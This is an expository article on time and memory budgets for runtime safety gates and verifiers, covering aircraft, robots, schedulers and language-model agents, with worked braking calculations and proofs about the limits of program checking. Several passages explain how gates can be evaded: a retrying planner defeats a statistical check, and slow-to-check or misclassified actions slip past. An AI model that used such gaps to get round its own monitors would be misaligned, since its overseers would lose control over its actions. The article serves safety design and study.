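# Time and memory limits for formal verification and planning in safety-critical AI

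## What a runtime safety gate is and what its budgets limit

A runtime safety gate is a component that allows, blocks or replaces a proposed action before it takes effect. Engineers fit them to aircraft, road vehicles and robot arms, and more recently to software agents that run on language models. The gate must finish its check before the action is due, on the system's own computer, so its designers give it a budget, which is a fixed limit on the time, computing steps or memory it may use for one decision. The planner, the program that proposes actions, needs a budget for the same reason. A tight budget rules out some kinds of proof and weakens others, so choosing the budget is partly a decision about safety.

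*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a training flight in May 2016 on which an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A gate called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicted the crash, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The fall averaged more than 900 feet a second, so one more second of computing would have used up roughly a third of the height that remained.

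### The decision loop

The planner proposes an action, the gate checks it, the system acts, and the cycle repeats. In the notation of Hobbs and colleagues, a primary controller outputs a desired input *u*<sub>des</sub>. The gate takes *u*<sub>des</sub> and the current state *x* and outputs the actual input *u*<sub>act</sub>. It must keep the state within the safety constraints and, where those leave room, keep *u*<sub>act</sub> as close as possible to *u*<sub>des</sub>. The primary controller can be a pilot, a conventional autopilot or a neural network, and the gate works the same way for each.

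Much of a gate's appeal is that it works the same way whichever planner it checks. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* that developers retrain learned planners far more often than anyone can recertify a whole system. If the safety argument depends only on the gate, a new planner needs no new argument. This holds only if the planner can reach the motors or tools only through the gate, and if a refusal hands control to a fallback, an action or controller already known to be safe.

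Some gates also become less reliable when a planner retries, even if the planner isn't hostile. Suppose a statistical check wrongly passes any given dangerous action 5% of the time. A planner submits dangerous candidates one after another, and the system executes the first that passes. Wan and colleagues calculate that, if the errors are independent, the chance that a dangerous action gets through is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 40%, after ten candidates, and 92% after fifty. Their remedy is to have the gate certify a whole set of actions at once, with the error rate applying to the set, so that it no longer matters how the planner picks from it.

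### Sound, complete, or "unknown"

A robot moves through a warehouse on a grid, one cell per step, while a person walks about at the same speed. Shelves fill some of the cells. The property, or exact statement that the gate must uphold, is that the robot never enters an occupied cell. Computer scientists call this a safety property because every violation happens at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can undo it. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) uses the formal version, in which every sequence of actions that breaks the property has a finite beginning that already breaks it. "The robot eventually delivers the parcel" is not a safety property, because there is no moment at which it has definitely failed.

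The planner proposes a route of ten steps. A verifier is a program that tries to prove that an action, plan or model meets the property. For each step *t* of the route, a simple verifier could count the rows and columns between the robot's planned cell and the cell where the person stands now. If the total is greater than *t*, the person cannot have reached the planned cell by then. Ten such distances, each larger than its step number, form a certificate, which is a finite piece of evidence that a separate program, the proof checker, can check. The proof checker is small enough to trust, and here it only has to recompute ten distances.

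A verifier is sound if it never approves anything that breaks the property. The distance check is sound as long as the person moves at most one cell per step, and every proof about the physical world rests on some assumption of this kind. A verifier is complete if it reaches the right verdict on every input, given enough time and memory. The distance check is incomplete. It ignores the shelves, so it cannot clear a route down an aisle that the person could reach only by a long detour. On such a route it abstains, meaning it returns "unknown". A verifier may abstain because its method is too coarse, as here, or because its budget ran out. A verifier that abstains on every input would never let the robot move, but it would still be sound, so soundness alone is easy to achieve.

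### Finding a proof, checking a proof, finding a plan

People often speak of "the cost of verification" as one figure. It covers two jobs, and planning is a third.

A planner searches through possible sequences of actions. If an agent can move in four directions or wait at each step, ten steps give 5<sup>10</sup> routes, nearly ten million, so the planner needs a method that avoids trying them all. This search usually runs inside the decision loop because each situation is new.

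Finding a proof means searching among possible arguments, while checking one means following an argument already found. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, compare the two tasks to finding a needle in a haystack and confirming that it is a needle. They note that a proof checker can be written in a few hundred lines of code. Checking often takes far less computation than finding, but nothing guarantees this, so proof checkers need budgets too. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives an example in which checking is slow. A certificate that a program will perform a forbidden operation can consist of just the number of the step at which it does so. Checking that certificate means running the program for that many steps, so a thirteen-digit certificate can require a trillion steps of checking.

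The gate has to check a certificate inside the loop whenever the certificate concerns the particular action being proposed, but the proof can often be found earlier. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that heads for an obstacle and can brake at one unit of acceleration. Stopping from speed *v* takes a distance of *v*²/2, so the vehicle is safe at distance *d* exactly when *v*² ≤ 2*d*. Designers derive that inequality once, in advance, and the gate then needs only one comparison per decision. Nobody can work out such a formula for complicated machines, so the gate must instead simulate a braking or escape manoeuvre for each decision and confirm that it ends somewhere safe. Designers can also combine the two methods, and the larger the safe region they compute in advance, the shorter the simulation the gate has to run. Simulation adapts better to changed surroundings, but its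 predictions become less reliable the further ahead it runs.

The same division appears in software. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) prove properties of the program through which an AI agent acts, not of the agent itself. Their proof assumes the AI might return any action of the permitted types, and shows that the program enforces its policy for every one of them. At run time the program applies the policy without any proof search. The guarantee covers only effects that pass through that program, and it cannot cover properties such as truthfulness, which depend on what the AI's words mean. Engineers must complete the proof beforehand. Moon and Varshney identify manual proof work as the historical bottleneck and use language models to do much of it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, likewise predicts that AI coding agents will make verified software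 cheaper.

Checks done before deployment can cover only what someone could describe in advance. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, finds that these checks assume a finite workflow defined beforehand, while most language-model agents make up their plans as they go. A check inside the agent's loop can handle an improvised action, but only once the agent has generated it.

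### Why the gate needs a limit at all

The plainest reason to limit a safety gate's time is that a late verdict is useless. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, runtime protection has to respond while intervention is still feasible. Planning needs a time limit for the same reason. *Technical Report* (2019), on fast quadrotor flight, requires a timeout on planning. If the drone finds no new safe plan in time, it continues with the previous one, which always ends in a manoeuvre that brings it to a hover. The time available varies enormously between systems. According to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026), an action by a software agent takes from about 100 milliseconds to several seconds, and the paper's own gate decides in microseconds.

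Memory gets less attention than time, but running out of it can cause a more abrupt failure. Many verifiers record every situation they have examined, and each additional yes-or-no fact about the world doubles the number of possible situations. Thirty such facts give more than a billion situations, which fill a gigabyte at one byte each. A verifier that runs out of memory typically crashes, whereas it can still return "unknown" if it runs out of time. If it shares a computer with the fallback controller, the controller may crash too. Onboard computers are also often small. Hobbs and colleagues list size, weight, power, vibration and radiation among the constraints on processing and memory, and for that reason simple gates may be chosen over optimal ones.

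A verifier with no limit may never finish checking some inputs. Pérez-Acle describes a program that tries to solve a puzzle and opens a safe only if it succeeds. The program is harmless exactly when the puzzle has no solution, and the verifier may search forever for a proof that none exists. No verifier can certify every safe program, however long it runs. A planner could produce such an input by accident, or an attacker could produce one on purpose.

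Designers must decide what happens to an action when the time limit stops the verifier's search. If the system allows the action, any input that is slow to check can get past the gate. A gate that fails closed refuses the action after a timeout, a crash or an unknown verdict. *The Alignment Flywheel* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents, fails closed for high-risk actions and may let lower-risk ones pass, with mandatory logging and escalation. This compromise is reasonable if the system classifies risk reliably, since an attacker who can get a high-risk action classified as lower-risk only needs to make it slow to check.

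### What a budget buys

Four quantities trade against one another: time, memory, the strength of the guarantee, and the share of safe actions that the gate wrongly refuses.

In the warehouse, the distance check needs only a few subtractions per step and almost no memory, but it rejects safe routes behind shelves. A better verifier searches outward from the person across the actual floor map and computes the earliest time the person could reach each cell, so it rejects only routes on which a collision is possible. However, it has to visit and store up to 2*t*² + 2*t* + 1 cells for a route of *t* steps, or 221 cells for ten steps and 20,201 for a hundred. If that is too much, the designer can shorten the horizon, the stretch of future that the check covers, and guarantee only three steps of a ten-step route. Alternatively, the verifier can simulate a hundred random walks for the person and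 approve the route if none of them hits the robot. This is quick and needs little memory, but the check is no longer sound.

Designers of real systems make the same trade-offs. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026), a survey of robotic manipulation, reports that they have turned to learned and heuristic verifiers, which give weaker assurance, because exhaustive checks take so much computation.

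Wrongful refusals are the easiest of the four to underrate. Ray measures them as the probability that the gate alters an action, given that the action complied with the policy. The developers of Auto GCAS, the F-16 system, put "do no harm" and "do not interfere" ahead of preventing collisions in their list of requirements. This order makes sense because the system protects nobody if pilots switch it off, and one pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead them to do so. The developers therefore measured when pilots felt that a recovery was due, and chose to intervene with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, which leaves little time for a slow check. Hobbs and colleagues observe that lift doors need the opposite balance, because failing to notice a person in the doorway is far worse than reopening for no reason.

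More computing cannot prevent every refusal. Wan and colleagues prove that no gate can be both reliable and useful in situations that call for different decisions but that its sensors cannot tell apart. For language-model agents, the trade-offs among computing time, safety and usefulness are mostly unknown. Dantas and colleagues found no method that combined soundness, completeness and scalability while keeping the agent useful. Only one of the six runtime systems whose overhead they compared had a figure in milliseconds. They sensibly propose choosing the system that completes the largest share of tasks both safely and correctly, subject to a latency budget and a minimum coverage of the required properties. None of the 38 studies reports enough data to apply this rule.

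### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Much of the current interest in gates that require proofs goes back to a position paper by Dalrymple and colleagues. They argue that testing alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers may miss failures and real conditions may drift away from those tested. Besides the AI itself, a "guaranteed safe" system has three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI's outputs affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that must approve any output before it reaches the world. Ray counts recent guardrails for language-model agents as part of this programme, although most of them come with measured violation rates rather than the guarantees Dalrymple and colleagues ask for. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) endorsed the research direction but judged that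 existing methods could not give strong assurances about how the most advanced models behave.

The guarantee is relative to the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues calculate how much errors in that model reduce the confidence a proof supports. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof covering *n* steps supports a confidence of at least (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this lower bound is about 90% over a hundred steps and 37% over a thousand, even if the proof is flawless.

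The proposal is much less definite about how much computation verification may use. Its definition calls for guarantees that take "bounded computational resources" into account, yet the formal appendix allows a verifier that never terminates and instead produces better and better estimates. Such a verifier is an anytime algorithm, which has a usable answer early and improves it while time remains. A gate with a deadline can use only the estimate available at that point, which may still be too wide to justify approval. The proposal does suggest making verification easier by approving the AI's output for a limited period and shutting down or switching to a safe mode if the next verification fails. It doesn't specify how long that period should be, or how much time and memory the verifier may use.

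## Working out how much time the check may take

Every fallback has a last moment at which it still works. After that, for example, a vehicle is too close to the wall to brake, or an aircraft is too low to pull up. Designers can work out how long a gate's check may take by starting with the time available before that moment and subtracting the time needed for everything else that must happen first, such as sensing, planning and starting the fallback.

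### The Simplex architecture

Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car will hit the wall in about 14 milliseconds, whatever the driver or the computer does. A gate that checks only whether a collision has happened would detect no problem at this point. The gate has to intervene earlier, while braking can still prevent the crash.

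The classic design for this is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes its three parts. An advanced controller, which performs well but is unverified, runs the system in normal conditions. The fallback is a simpler safety controller, certified in advance, that can keep the system inside a safe region. The gate is a decision module, also certified, that watches the system and hands control to the safety controller if the system could otherwise leave the safe region before the next update.

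The decision module runs at fixed intervals and leaves the advanced controller in charge only if two conditions hold. Every state the system could reach before the next decision must be safe, and the safety controller must be able to recover from every state the system could be in at that decision. Without the second condition, the system could reach the next decision undamaged but already certain to crash. A longer interval gives the system more time to reach an unsafe or unrecoverable state, so the module has to switch to the safety controller earlier.

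The point of no return can be a battery level rather than a distance. Phan and colleagues study a small ground rover that must never run out of power, and its fallback is to drive back to the last charging station. They prove that the way back uses no more energy than the way out. The rover must therefore turn back before it has used half its charge, leaving a margin for the energy it might use before the next decision. The proof also requires the steering component to switch to its own safety controller when the rover turns back, because its ordinary controller might use more energy on the way back.

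Phan and colleagues assume that the components' computing time is negligible. That is reasonable for a gate that compares two numbers, but for a gate that searches for a proof, the calculation needs to include the gate's computing time.

### Braking within sight

Suppose a vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² and its sensors see 30 metres ahead. Sensing, planning and actuation take 0.3 seconds in total, and the gate's check takes *T* seconds. A stationary obstacle comes into view at the edge of the sensors' range. Until the brakes act, the vehicle continues at speed *v* and covers *v*(0.3 + *T*) metres. Braking then takes *v*²/(2 × 5), or *v*²/10, metres. The vehicle stops in time if

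*v*²/10 + *v*(0.3 + *T*) ≤ 30.

If the check takes 0.2 seconds, the condition becomes *v*² + 5*v* ≤ 300, and the highest speed that satisfies it is 15 m/s. The vehicle then travels 7.5 metres before the brakes act and 22.5 metres while braking. If the check takes 1.2 seconds, the condition becomes *v*² + 15*v* ≤ 300, and the highest speed is about 11.4 m/s.

| Check time *T* | Highest safe speed | Distance before the brakes act | Braking distance |
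|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 15.9 m/s | 4.8 m | 25.2 m |
| 0.2 s | 15.0 m/s | 7.5 m | 22.5 m |
| 0.5 s | 13.8 m/s | 11.0 m | 19.0 m |
| 1.2 s | 11.4 m/s | 17.1 m | 12.9 m |
| 2.7 s | 7.9 m/s | 23.7 m | 6.3 m |

The vehicle stops within 30 metres in every row, so a slower proof means driving more slowly but need not make the vehicle less safe. Increasing the checking time from 0.2 to 1.2 seconds reduces the speed by about a quarter, so each kilometre takes 88 seconds instead of 67.

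Designers often know the speed they want and need to work out how long the check may take. Rearranging the condition gives *T* ≤ 30/*v* − *v*/10 − 0.3. The check may take 1.7 seconds at 10 m/s, 1.0 second at 12 m/s and 0.2 seconds at 15 m/s. Above about 15.9 m/s there is no time for any check, so a faster verifier would not help, and the vehicle would need better brakes or longer-range sensors.

The time budget is only as accurate as the other numbers in the formula. On a wet road that halves the braking deceleration to 2.5 m/s², a vehicle with a 0.2-second check can safely go no faster than about 11.1 m/s. The rain therefore lowers the safe speed slightly more than an extra second of proof search would. The formula also assumes that a sensor reading begins when the obstacle appears. If the vehicle finishes one cycle of sensing, planning, checking and acting before it begins the next, an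 obstacle that appears just after a reading may go undetected for another 0.5 seconds. The total delay is then 1.0 second, and the highest safe speed falls from 15 to 13 m/s.

A slow check may still be worth having if it is more precise. Suppose the 1.2-second check never refuses a safe route, while the 0.2-second check sometimes does, and each wrongful refusal brings the vehicle to a full stop. If the vehicle accelerates again at 2 m/s², each stop adds a little over 5 seconds. The quick check saves 21 seconds per kilometre, so it is better on travel time alone unless it causes more than four needless stops per kilometre, though passengers and the drivers behind would object to far fewer stops than that.

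### Why an average will not do

The time *T* in the braking formula must be the worst case. Suppose the check takes 0.2 seconds on average but occasionally 1.2 seconds, and the designers allow a speed of 15 m/s based on the average. When the check is slow, the vehicle travels 22.5 metres before it starts to brake. It then has only 7.5 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s.

The same code can take very different times to run, depending on which branches it follows, what is in the processor's fast memory and which other programs interrupt it. Engineers therefore use the worst-case execution time, which is the longest a program can take on a given processor across all permitted inputs and hardware states.

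A check's worst case can take far longer than its average. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a Simplex gate built for a wheeled robot. Over 81,749 decisions on the real robot, the gate took 0.028 milliseconds on average. The slowest decision took 4.13 milliseconds, nearly 150 times as long and more than 100 standard deviations above the mean. Both fit easily into the robot's control period of 50 milliseconds. But the test covered only 68 minutes of driving at 20 decisions a second, and the slowest decision observed is only a lower bound on the worst case. Jäger and colleagues therefore call for a formal timing analysis.

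An upper bound on the running time is easiest to find when every loop in the program runs a known number of times. Some gates solve an optimisation problem in each cycle to find the smallest safe change to the proposed action. Jäger and colleagues point out that for many vehicles this problem has no convenient mathematical form, which makes it hard for the solver to meet a firm time limit. They also note that a late or failed solution can void the safety guarantee.

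The running time of a proof search is often even harder to bound. The practical solution is a timer that stops the search and starts the fallback. *T* in the braking formula is then the timer's setting, even if some proofs would have taken an hour. The designers still need worst-case times for the timer, the switch and the fallback, but these are much simpler programs than a verifier.

### What to do when the time runs out

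When the timer expires, the gate can block the action, let the system continue with the last plan it approved, or switch to the safety controller.

Refusing an action is safe if the system can safely stay as it is. If a gate blocks a payment because the check timed out, the money remains in the account and the software agent can submit the payment again, so the timeout causes a delay and perhaps a late fee. But if an agent has taken a hospital's database offline to upgrade it, and the gate refuses the command that would bring it back, the refusal prolongs the outage.

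If the gate rejects a steering command and does nothing else, the aircraft flies on with its controls where they were, possibly towards a hillside. The gate must therefore supply another command, and which commands are safe depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues note that ground vehicles, and aircraft that can take off vertically, can stop in a safe place. A fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay up, so designers may give it a safe circle to loiter in. For spacecraft, designers can compute a set of safe orbits.

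Continuing with the last approved plan causes the least disruption, because nothing changes when the timer expires. It works if the gate approved the whole plan, including a safe ending, as with the quadrotor whose plans always finish in a hover. But the gate approved the plan using earlier sensor data, and someone may have stepped into the road since. The approval must therefore allow for whatever other people and vehicles could do until the plan ends, which makes long plans harder to approve.

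The safety controller reacts to the current state, so it copes better with a gust of wind or a patch of ice. But it can recover only from certain states, so the gate must switch to it before the system leaves them. According to Hobbs and colleagues, rapid switching between controllers can wear out actuators, and a car that intervenes only with full braking is unpleasant to ride in. Jäger and colleagues limit the switching by returning control to the unverified controller only once the robot is well inside a region where its safety controller is stable.

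A system can combine the three responses. A car might finish the approved part of its plan, then brake under the safety controller and reject any command to drive on until a check succeeds.

### Three kinds of switching rule

A gate with a safety controller needs a rule for when to switch. Jäger and colleagues sort existing rules into three families, which differ in how much work they require at run time.

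*Analytical approximations* are formulas that designers derive in advance. The gate predicts the state one control period ahead and evaluates the formula, which takes very little time. The guarantee depends on the mathematical certificate behind the formula, and if that certificate is restrictive, the gate switches earlier than necessary.

*Proofs on demand* are computed at run time. In some designs, the gate predicts one step ahead and computes which states the system could reach only if the prediction falls outside the region already known to be recoverable. In others, it verifies a sequence of commands and uses a stored safe sequence if the check times out. These gates interfere least with the unverified controller because they check only the current situation, but they may miss their deadlines on a small onboard computer.

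*Static set approximations* use one fixed region, usually an ellipsoid, from which the safety controller can always recover. The gate only has to test whether the state lies inside this region, which takes little computation. But for most complicated machines an ellipsoid fits the true region badly, so the gate also intervenes in many states from which recovery is possible.

Formulas and fixed sets suit a short deadline because their worst-case times are easy to bound. Proofs on demand are defensible if a stored fallback is ready before the search starts, since a timeout then reduces performance without making the system unsafe.

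Jäger and colleagues combine the speed of a fixed set with some of the flexibility of a run-time proof. For each range of path curvature, they compute in advance the states from which a safety controller can bring the robot back without straying more than a metre from its path. This took about 100 minutes on a laptop for each setting of the controller. At run time, the gate identifies which curvatures lie ahead and tests whether the predicted state belongs to all the matching sets. Because it ignores bends that do not occur on this stretch of the path, it interferes less than a gate that uses a single set to cover every possible bend.

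The gate was fast, but its designers still had to decide how far ahead it should predict. In an idealised simulation, a look-ahead of one control period, or 50 milliseconds, was enough. Across 4,000 runs in which a fault reversed the steering for three seconds, the robot never strayed more than 0.982 metres. With the same look-ahead, the real robot deviated by 5 to 11 metres when faults occurred. A look-ahead of half a second kept it within a metre in seven of nine test settings, and three quarters of a second kept it within 0.69 metres in all nine. The mathematical model had left out wheel slip, slow actuators and limits on acceleration. Most of the look-ahead was needed to cover these omissions, which required several hundred milliseconds of extra margin, while the computation never took more than about 4 milliseconds.

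### A quick test in place of an exact one

A check may also have to wait while other programs use the processor, so one that needs 0.2 seconds of computing may finish much later than 0.2 seconds after the request. The safety argument therefore has to cover the scheduler, the program that decides what runs where and when.

*Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (Blanco, Russo and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate to a learned scheduler, which assigns work to six simulated chips specialised for running neural networks. Some jobs have hard deadlines, which they must never miss, and others have soft deadlines, which they may miss with some loss of quality. Every 5 milliseconds, the scheduler proposes which piece of work to run next on which chip. Before the chips follow the proposal, the gate must establish that all the hard deadlines will still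 be met.

An exact test would check whether any arrangement of the remaining work meets every hard deadline. Adding up the work is not enough. Blanco and colleagues give the example of two processors with 10 units of time each and three jobs of 6 units each. The jobs need 18 units and the processors have 20, but one processor would have to run two jobs, which takes 12. With many jobs of different lengths, the gate would have to search through possible arrangements. Even this simplified version of the problem is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case quickly.

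The gate uses a simpler test instead. Before the system starts, engineers construct a reference schedule that meets every hard deadline even if each job takes its worst-case time. At run time the gate compares the proposal with the reference at a cut-off point shortly after the next decision. It accepts the proposal if four conditions hold:

- The proposed schedule is possible on the chips and respects the order in which pieces of work depend on each other.
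- Any hard-deadline job that finishes before the cut-off finishes on time.
- By the cut-off, the proposal completes all the hard-deadline work that the reference would have completed.
- No piece of work finishes too late for the next piece to start at its time in the reference.

If all four conditions hold, the chips can return to the reference schedule after the cut-off and still meet every hard deadline. If any fails, the gate discards the proposal and the chips follow the reference schedule until the next decision. The test is sound if the worst-case times are right, but it is incomplete, so it may reject some safe proposals. Its running time grows only in proportion to the number of pieces of hard-deadline work.

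Blanco and colleagues also bound the scheduler's time by giving it at most 64 pieces of work at once, leaving out soft-deadline work if more are waiting. The learned policy then needs at most 37.9 microseconds, under 1% of the 5-millisecond period. Capping the input size is often the simplest way to get a worst-case bound, and it would work for many verifiers too.

With the gate in place, no admitted job missed a hard deadline, and under heavy load the system met 81.4% of the soft deadlines, compared with 59.5% for the best competing scheduler behind the same gate. When Blanco and colleagues removed the gate, the learned scheduler met 99.8% of the hard deadlines. At that rate, a job that runs 20 times a second would miss one deadline every 25 seconds. The guarantee depends on knowing the true worst-case time for every layer of every network. The experiments used times from profiling, which,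 like the robot's slowest observed decision, may be shorter than the true worst case.

### What aviation guidance requires

The standards body ASTM International publishes an aviation standard for gates of this kind. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021), deals mainly with uncrewed aircraft. Its architecture is close to Simplex, with a safety monitor that switches from an unassured "complex function" to an assured "recovery function".

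ASTM requires designers to "quantify and address the impact of timing and latency" on each component, from the sensor input to the end of the recovery, so timing the verifier alone is not enough. They must also set a threshold at which the monitor intervenes early enough to keep the aircraft within its safety bounds. They may need to allow time to detect that the aircraft has crossed the threshold, select a recovery function, initialise it, switch to it and carry out the manoeuvre. In the braking example at 15 m/s, 3.5 seconds pass between the sensor reading and standstill, and the check takes only 0.2 seconds of that.

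Two other requirements affect timeouts. Exactly one source must control the output at all times, so a gate cannot block a command without replacing it. The recovery function's output must also already be available when the monitor selects it. A design that starts computing its escape route only after the verifier times out would not comply, unless it had another recovery function ready in the meantime.

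The 2017 edition broke the total down more explicitly. Its text appears, struck through, in the marked-up comparison of the two editions, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021). Response time was the sum of an input delay for the sensors, a decision delay for the monitor and switch, and a delay before the recovery function began to act. Recovery time was the response time plus the duration of the manoeuvre. Designers set the threshold to leave at least that much time, with an optional safety buffer. The wording is no longer in force, but it is still a good guide for calculating a time budget.

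Neither edition's requirements set a maximum in milliseconds, which is sensible because the right figure for a hovering drone would be wrong for a fast jet. *ASTM F3269*, a paper by working group members Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, written while the 2021 edition was still out for ballot, explains how the group kept to higher-level requirements and left implementation to designers. It also sets out a rule of coverage, under which the aircraft needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep it safe at every operating point. Designers must forbid operation wherever either is missing. By the same rule, a vehicle whose check takes 0.2 seconds may not travel at 16 m/s, however rarely it would meet an obstacle.

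ASTM places the integration of hardware and software outside the standard's scope and tells designers to consider it separately. This leaves a large gap for anyone who needs a time limit, because a verifier's worst-case execution time depends on the program, the processor it runs on, and whatever else that processor has to run.

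## What no checker can do within a time limit

Better hardware and better algorithms can reduce a check's worst-case time, but when the proposed action is itself a program, no engineering can reduce that time below a certain minimum. Coding assistants constantly propose such actions. A language model writes a script, and a checker has to decide from the text whether the script may run. Pérez-Acle proves a lower bound on how long that decision takes in the worst case. A checker here is any program that reads another program and returns "safe" or "unsafe", whether by proof, simulation or guesswork. A program is safe if it never performs one forbidden operation, such as opening a safe.

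### With no limit on running time

A gate can confirm that a program breaks the rule by running an isolated copy until the violation occurs, but no method can confirm compliance for every program that keeps the rule. This is because of Turing's halting problem, which shows that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the run will ever stop.

If such a program, *D*, existed, we could use it to write another program, *G*. *G* takes a program's code as input and runs *D* to check whether that program stops when given its own code. *G* then loops forever if *D* returns "stops", and stops if *D* returns "runs forever". When *G* runs on its own code, whatever *D* returns is wrong, so *D* cannot exist.

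To certify safe programs, it would be enough to have a method that eventually confirms every program that never stops, even if it searched forever on the others. But such a method could be used to build *D*. Alternating steps of the method and the program being checked would always give an answer, because either the program would stop or the method would confirm that it never will.

A wrapper program links this limit to safety. It resembles the program that opens a safe only if it solves a puzzle, but its condition is that another program, *M*, stops. The wrapper runs *M* with all outside effects suppressed and opens the safe if *M* stops, so the wrapper is a safe program exactly when *M* never stops. If a verifier could eventually certify every safe program, it could also confirm that *M* never stops in every case where that is true, and no verifier can do this for all programs *M*.

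Some programs that are hard to check are short and easy to read. One checks each even number from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026. Mathematicians have found no exception below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, so the program would pass any practical test.

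Adding rules to a sound verifier cannot make it certify every safe program. For any sound verifier, Pérez-Acle constructs a program that searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one that the verifier would accept. If such a certificate existed, the verifier would approve an unsafe program. A sound verifier therefore accepts none, so the search never ends and the safe stays shut. The program is safe, but the verifier can never certify it. The program is longer than the verifier by a roughly constant amount, which was 938 to 949 characters for four simple sound verifiers of 64 to 409 characters. A designer could add this program to the approved list, but the same construction would then produce another safe program that the enlarged verifier could not certify.

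For some rules, a gate cannot reliably confirm even a violation. One example is the rule that a script must eventually answer every request. An answer to one request does not show that the next will be answered, and a request without an answer may only be waiting for a slow one. A gate has the same difficulty with confidentiality, the rule that a script's published output must not depend on a secret. Pérez-Acle proves that evidence can confirm a rule about visible behaviour only when a finite record settles it, as with "sends a signed log entry before writing any file". It is worth phrasing requirements this way where possible, but many important prohibitions, such as "never delete the customer database", cannot be rephrased like that.

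*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about security testing. However testers decide when to stop, they cannot conclude that software is safe just because no attack has succeeded so far.

### With a limit of *T* steps

Suppose the system stops every program after *T* steps. A gate can then always find out whether a program opens the safe within *T* steps by running a copy in isolation for *T* steps.

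The system has to enforce this limit with a timer because it cannot reliably check beforehand whether a program will finish in time. *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines* (2013) proves that no method can decide, for every program, whether it always finishes within *n* + 1 steps on inputs of length *n*. The proof uses another wrapper. On an input of length *n*, the wrapper simulates *M* and stops after *n* + 1 steps. If *M* stops first, the wrapper loops forever instead. The wrapper therefore keeps to the limit on every input exactly when *M* never stops.

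*T* limits how long the program being checked can run. The gate has a separate time limit, which is usually much shorter. For example, a script may be allowed to run for an hour while its user waits two seconds for the verdict. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker can always give the right answer about a script in much less than *T* steps.

The proof takes any checker *D* that is supposed to be always right and builds a program against it, called *d*<sub>*T*</sub>. This program has access to its own code and to the number *T*, and it works as follows:

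1. It runs *D* on the question of whether *d*<sub>*T*</sub> opens the safe within *T* steps.
2. If *D* returns "safe", it opens the safe.
3. If *D* returns "unsafe", it stops without doing anything.

Suppose *D* is fast enough for *d*<sub>*T*</sub> to get the verdict and act on it within *T* steps. If the verdict is "safe", the safe opens, and if the verdict is "unsafe", the safe never opens, so *D* is wrong either way. A checker that is always right must therefore be too slow for *d*<sub>*T*</sub> to act on its verdict in time. The timer then stops *d*<sub>*T*</sub> before it can act, and "safe" is the correct verdict.

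The argument rests on three assumptions. First, the programming language must be universal, or able to express any computation, so that *d*<sub>*T*</sub> can contain a copy of *D*. Second, a program must be able to refer to its own code, which a standard theorem guarantees in any universal language. Third, running *D* inside another program must not take vastly longer than running it directly, and on ordinary computers the slowdown is a constant factor. If that factor is ten and scripts may run for an hour, an always-correct checker on the same hardware needs at least about six minutes for *d*<sub>*T*</sub>.

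Refusing long scripts cannot protect a gate, because *d*<sub>*T*</sub> is short. An hour at a billion steps a second is 3.6 trillion steps, a number that fits in 42 bits. Adding one bit roughly doubles the time the script may run, and therefore the time the checker needs.

Pérez-Acle tried eight checkers against programs built in this way, with values of *T* from 8 to 1,024. The checker that simulated all *T* steps was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. One of the seven simulated half the steps, and the program built against it opened the safe two steps after the checker finished. Others searched the text for the forbidden operation, judged programs by their length, flipped a coin or always gave the same verdict.

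### When the program depends on outside events

Running a copy of a script for *T* steps shows what the script will do in those steps only if the real run will be identical. A script that reads web pages or waits for users can behave differently each time, and each yes-or-no choice that depends on such events doubles the number of possible runs.

*Many bounded versions of undecidable problems are NP-hard* (2022) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether some series of choices makes a program stop within *n* steps. NP-complete problems are the hardest of those whose solutions are quick to check. Deciding whether some series of choices opens the safe is just as hard, since a wrapper can open it whenever the program stops. If somebody supplies a harmful series of choices, the gate can confirm it in about *n* steps, but finding one or establishing that there is none is slow.

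Better algorithms can speed up this search somewhat. In 2026, AI systems from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a conjecture about how slow such searches have to be. Strassle and Subercaseaux (2026), in *Simulating Nondeterministic Turing Machines in Subexponential Deterministic Time*, applied the new algorithms to programs that make choices. For a program of *t* steps, they reduced the search time from 2 to a power proportional to *t* to 2 to a power proportional to *t*/√(log *t*). Ignoring constant factors, the exponent for a million steps is then about four and a half times smaller, but it is still above 200,000, so no gate could finish the search.

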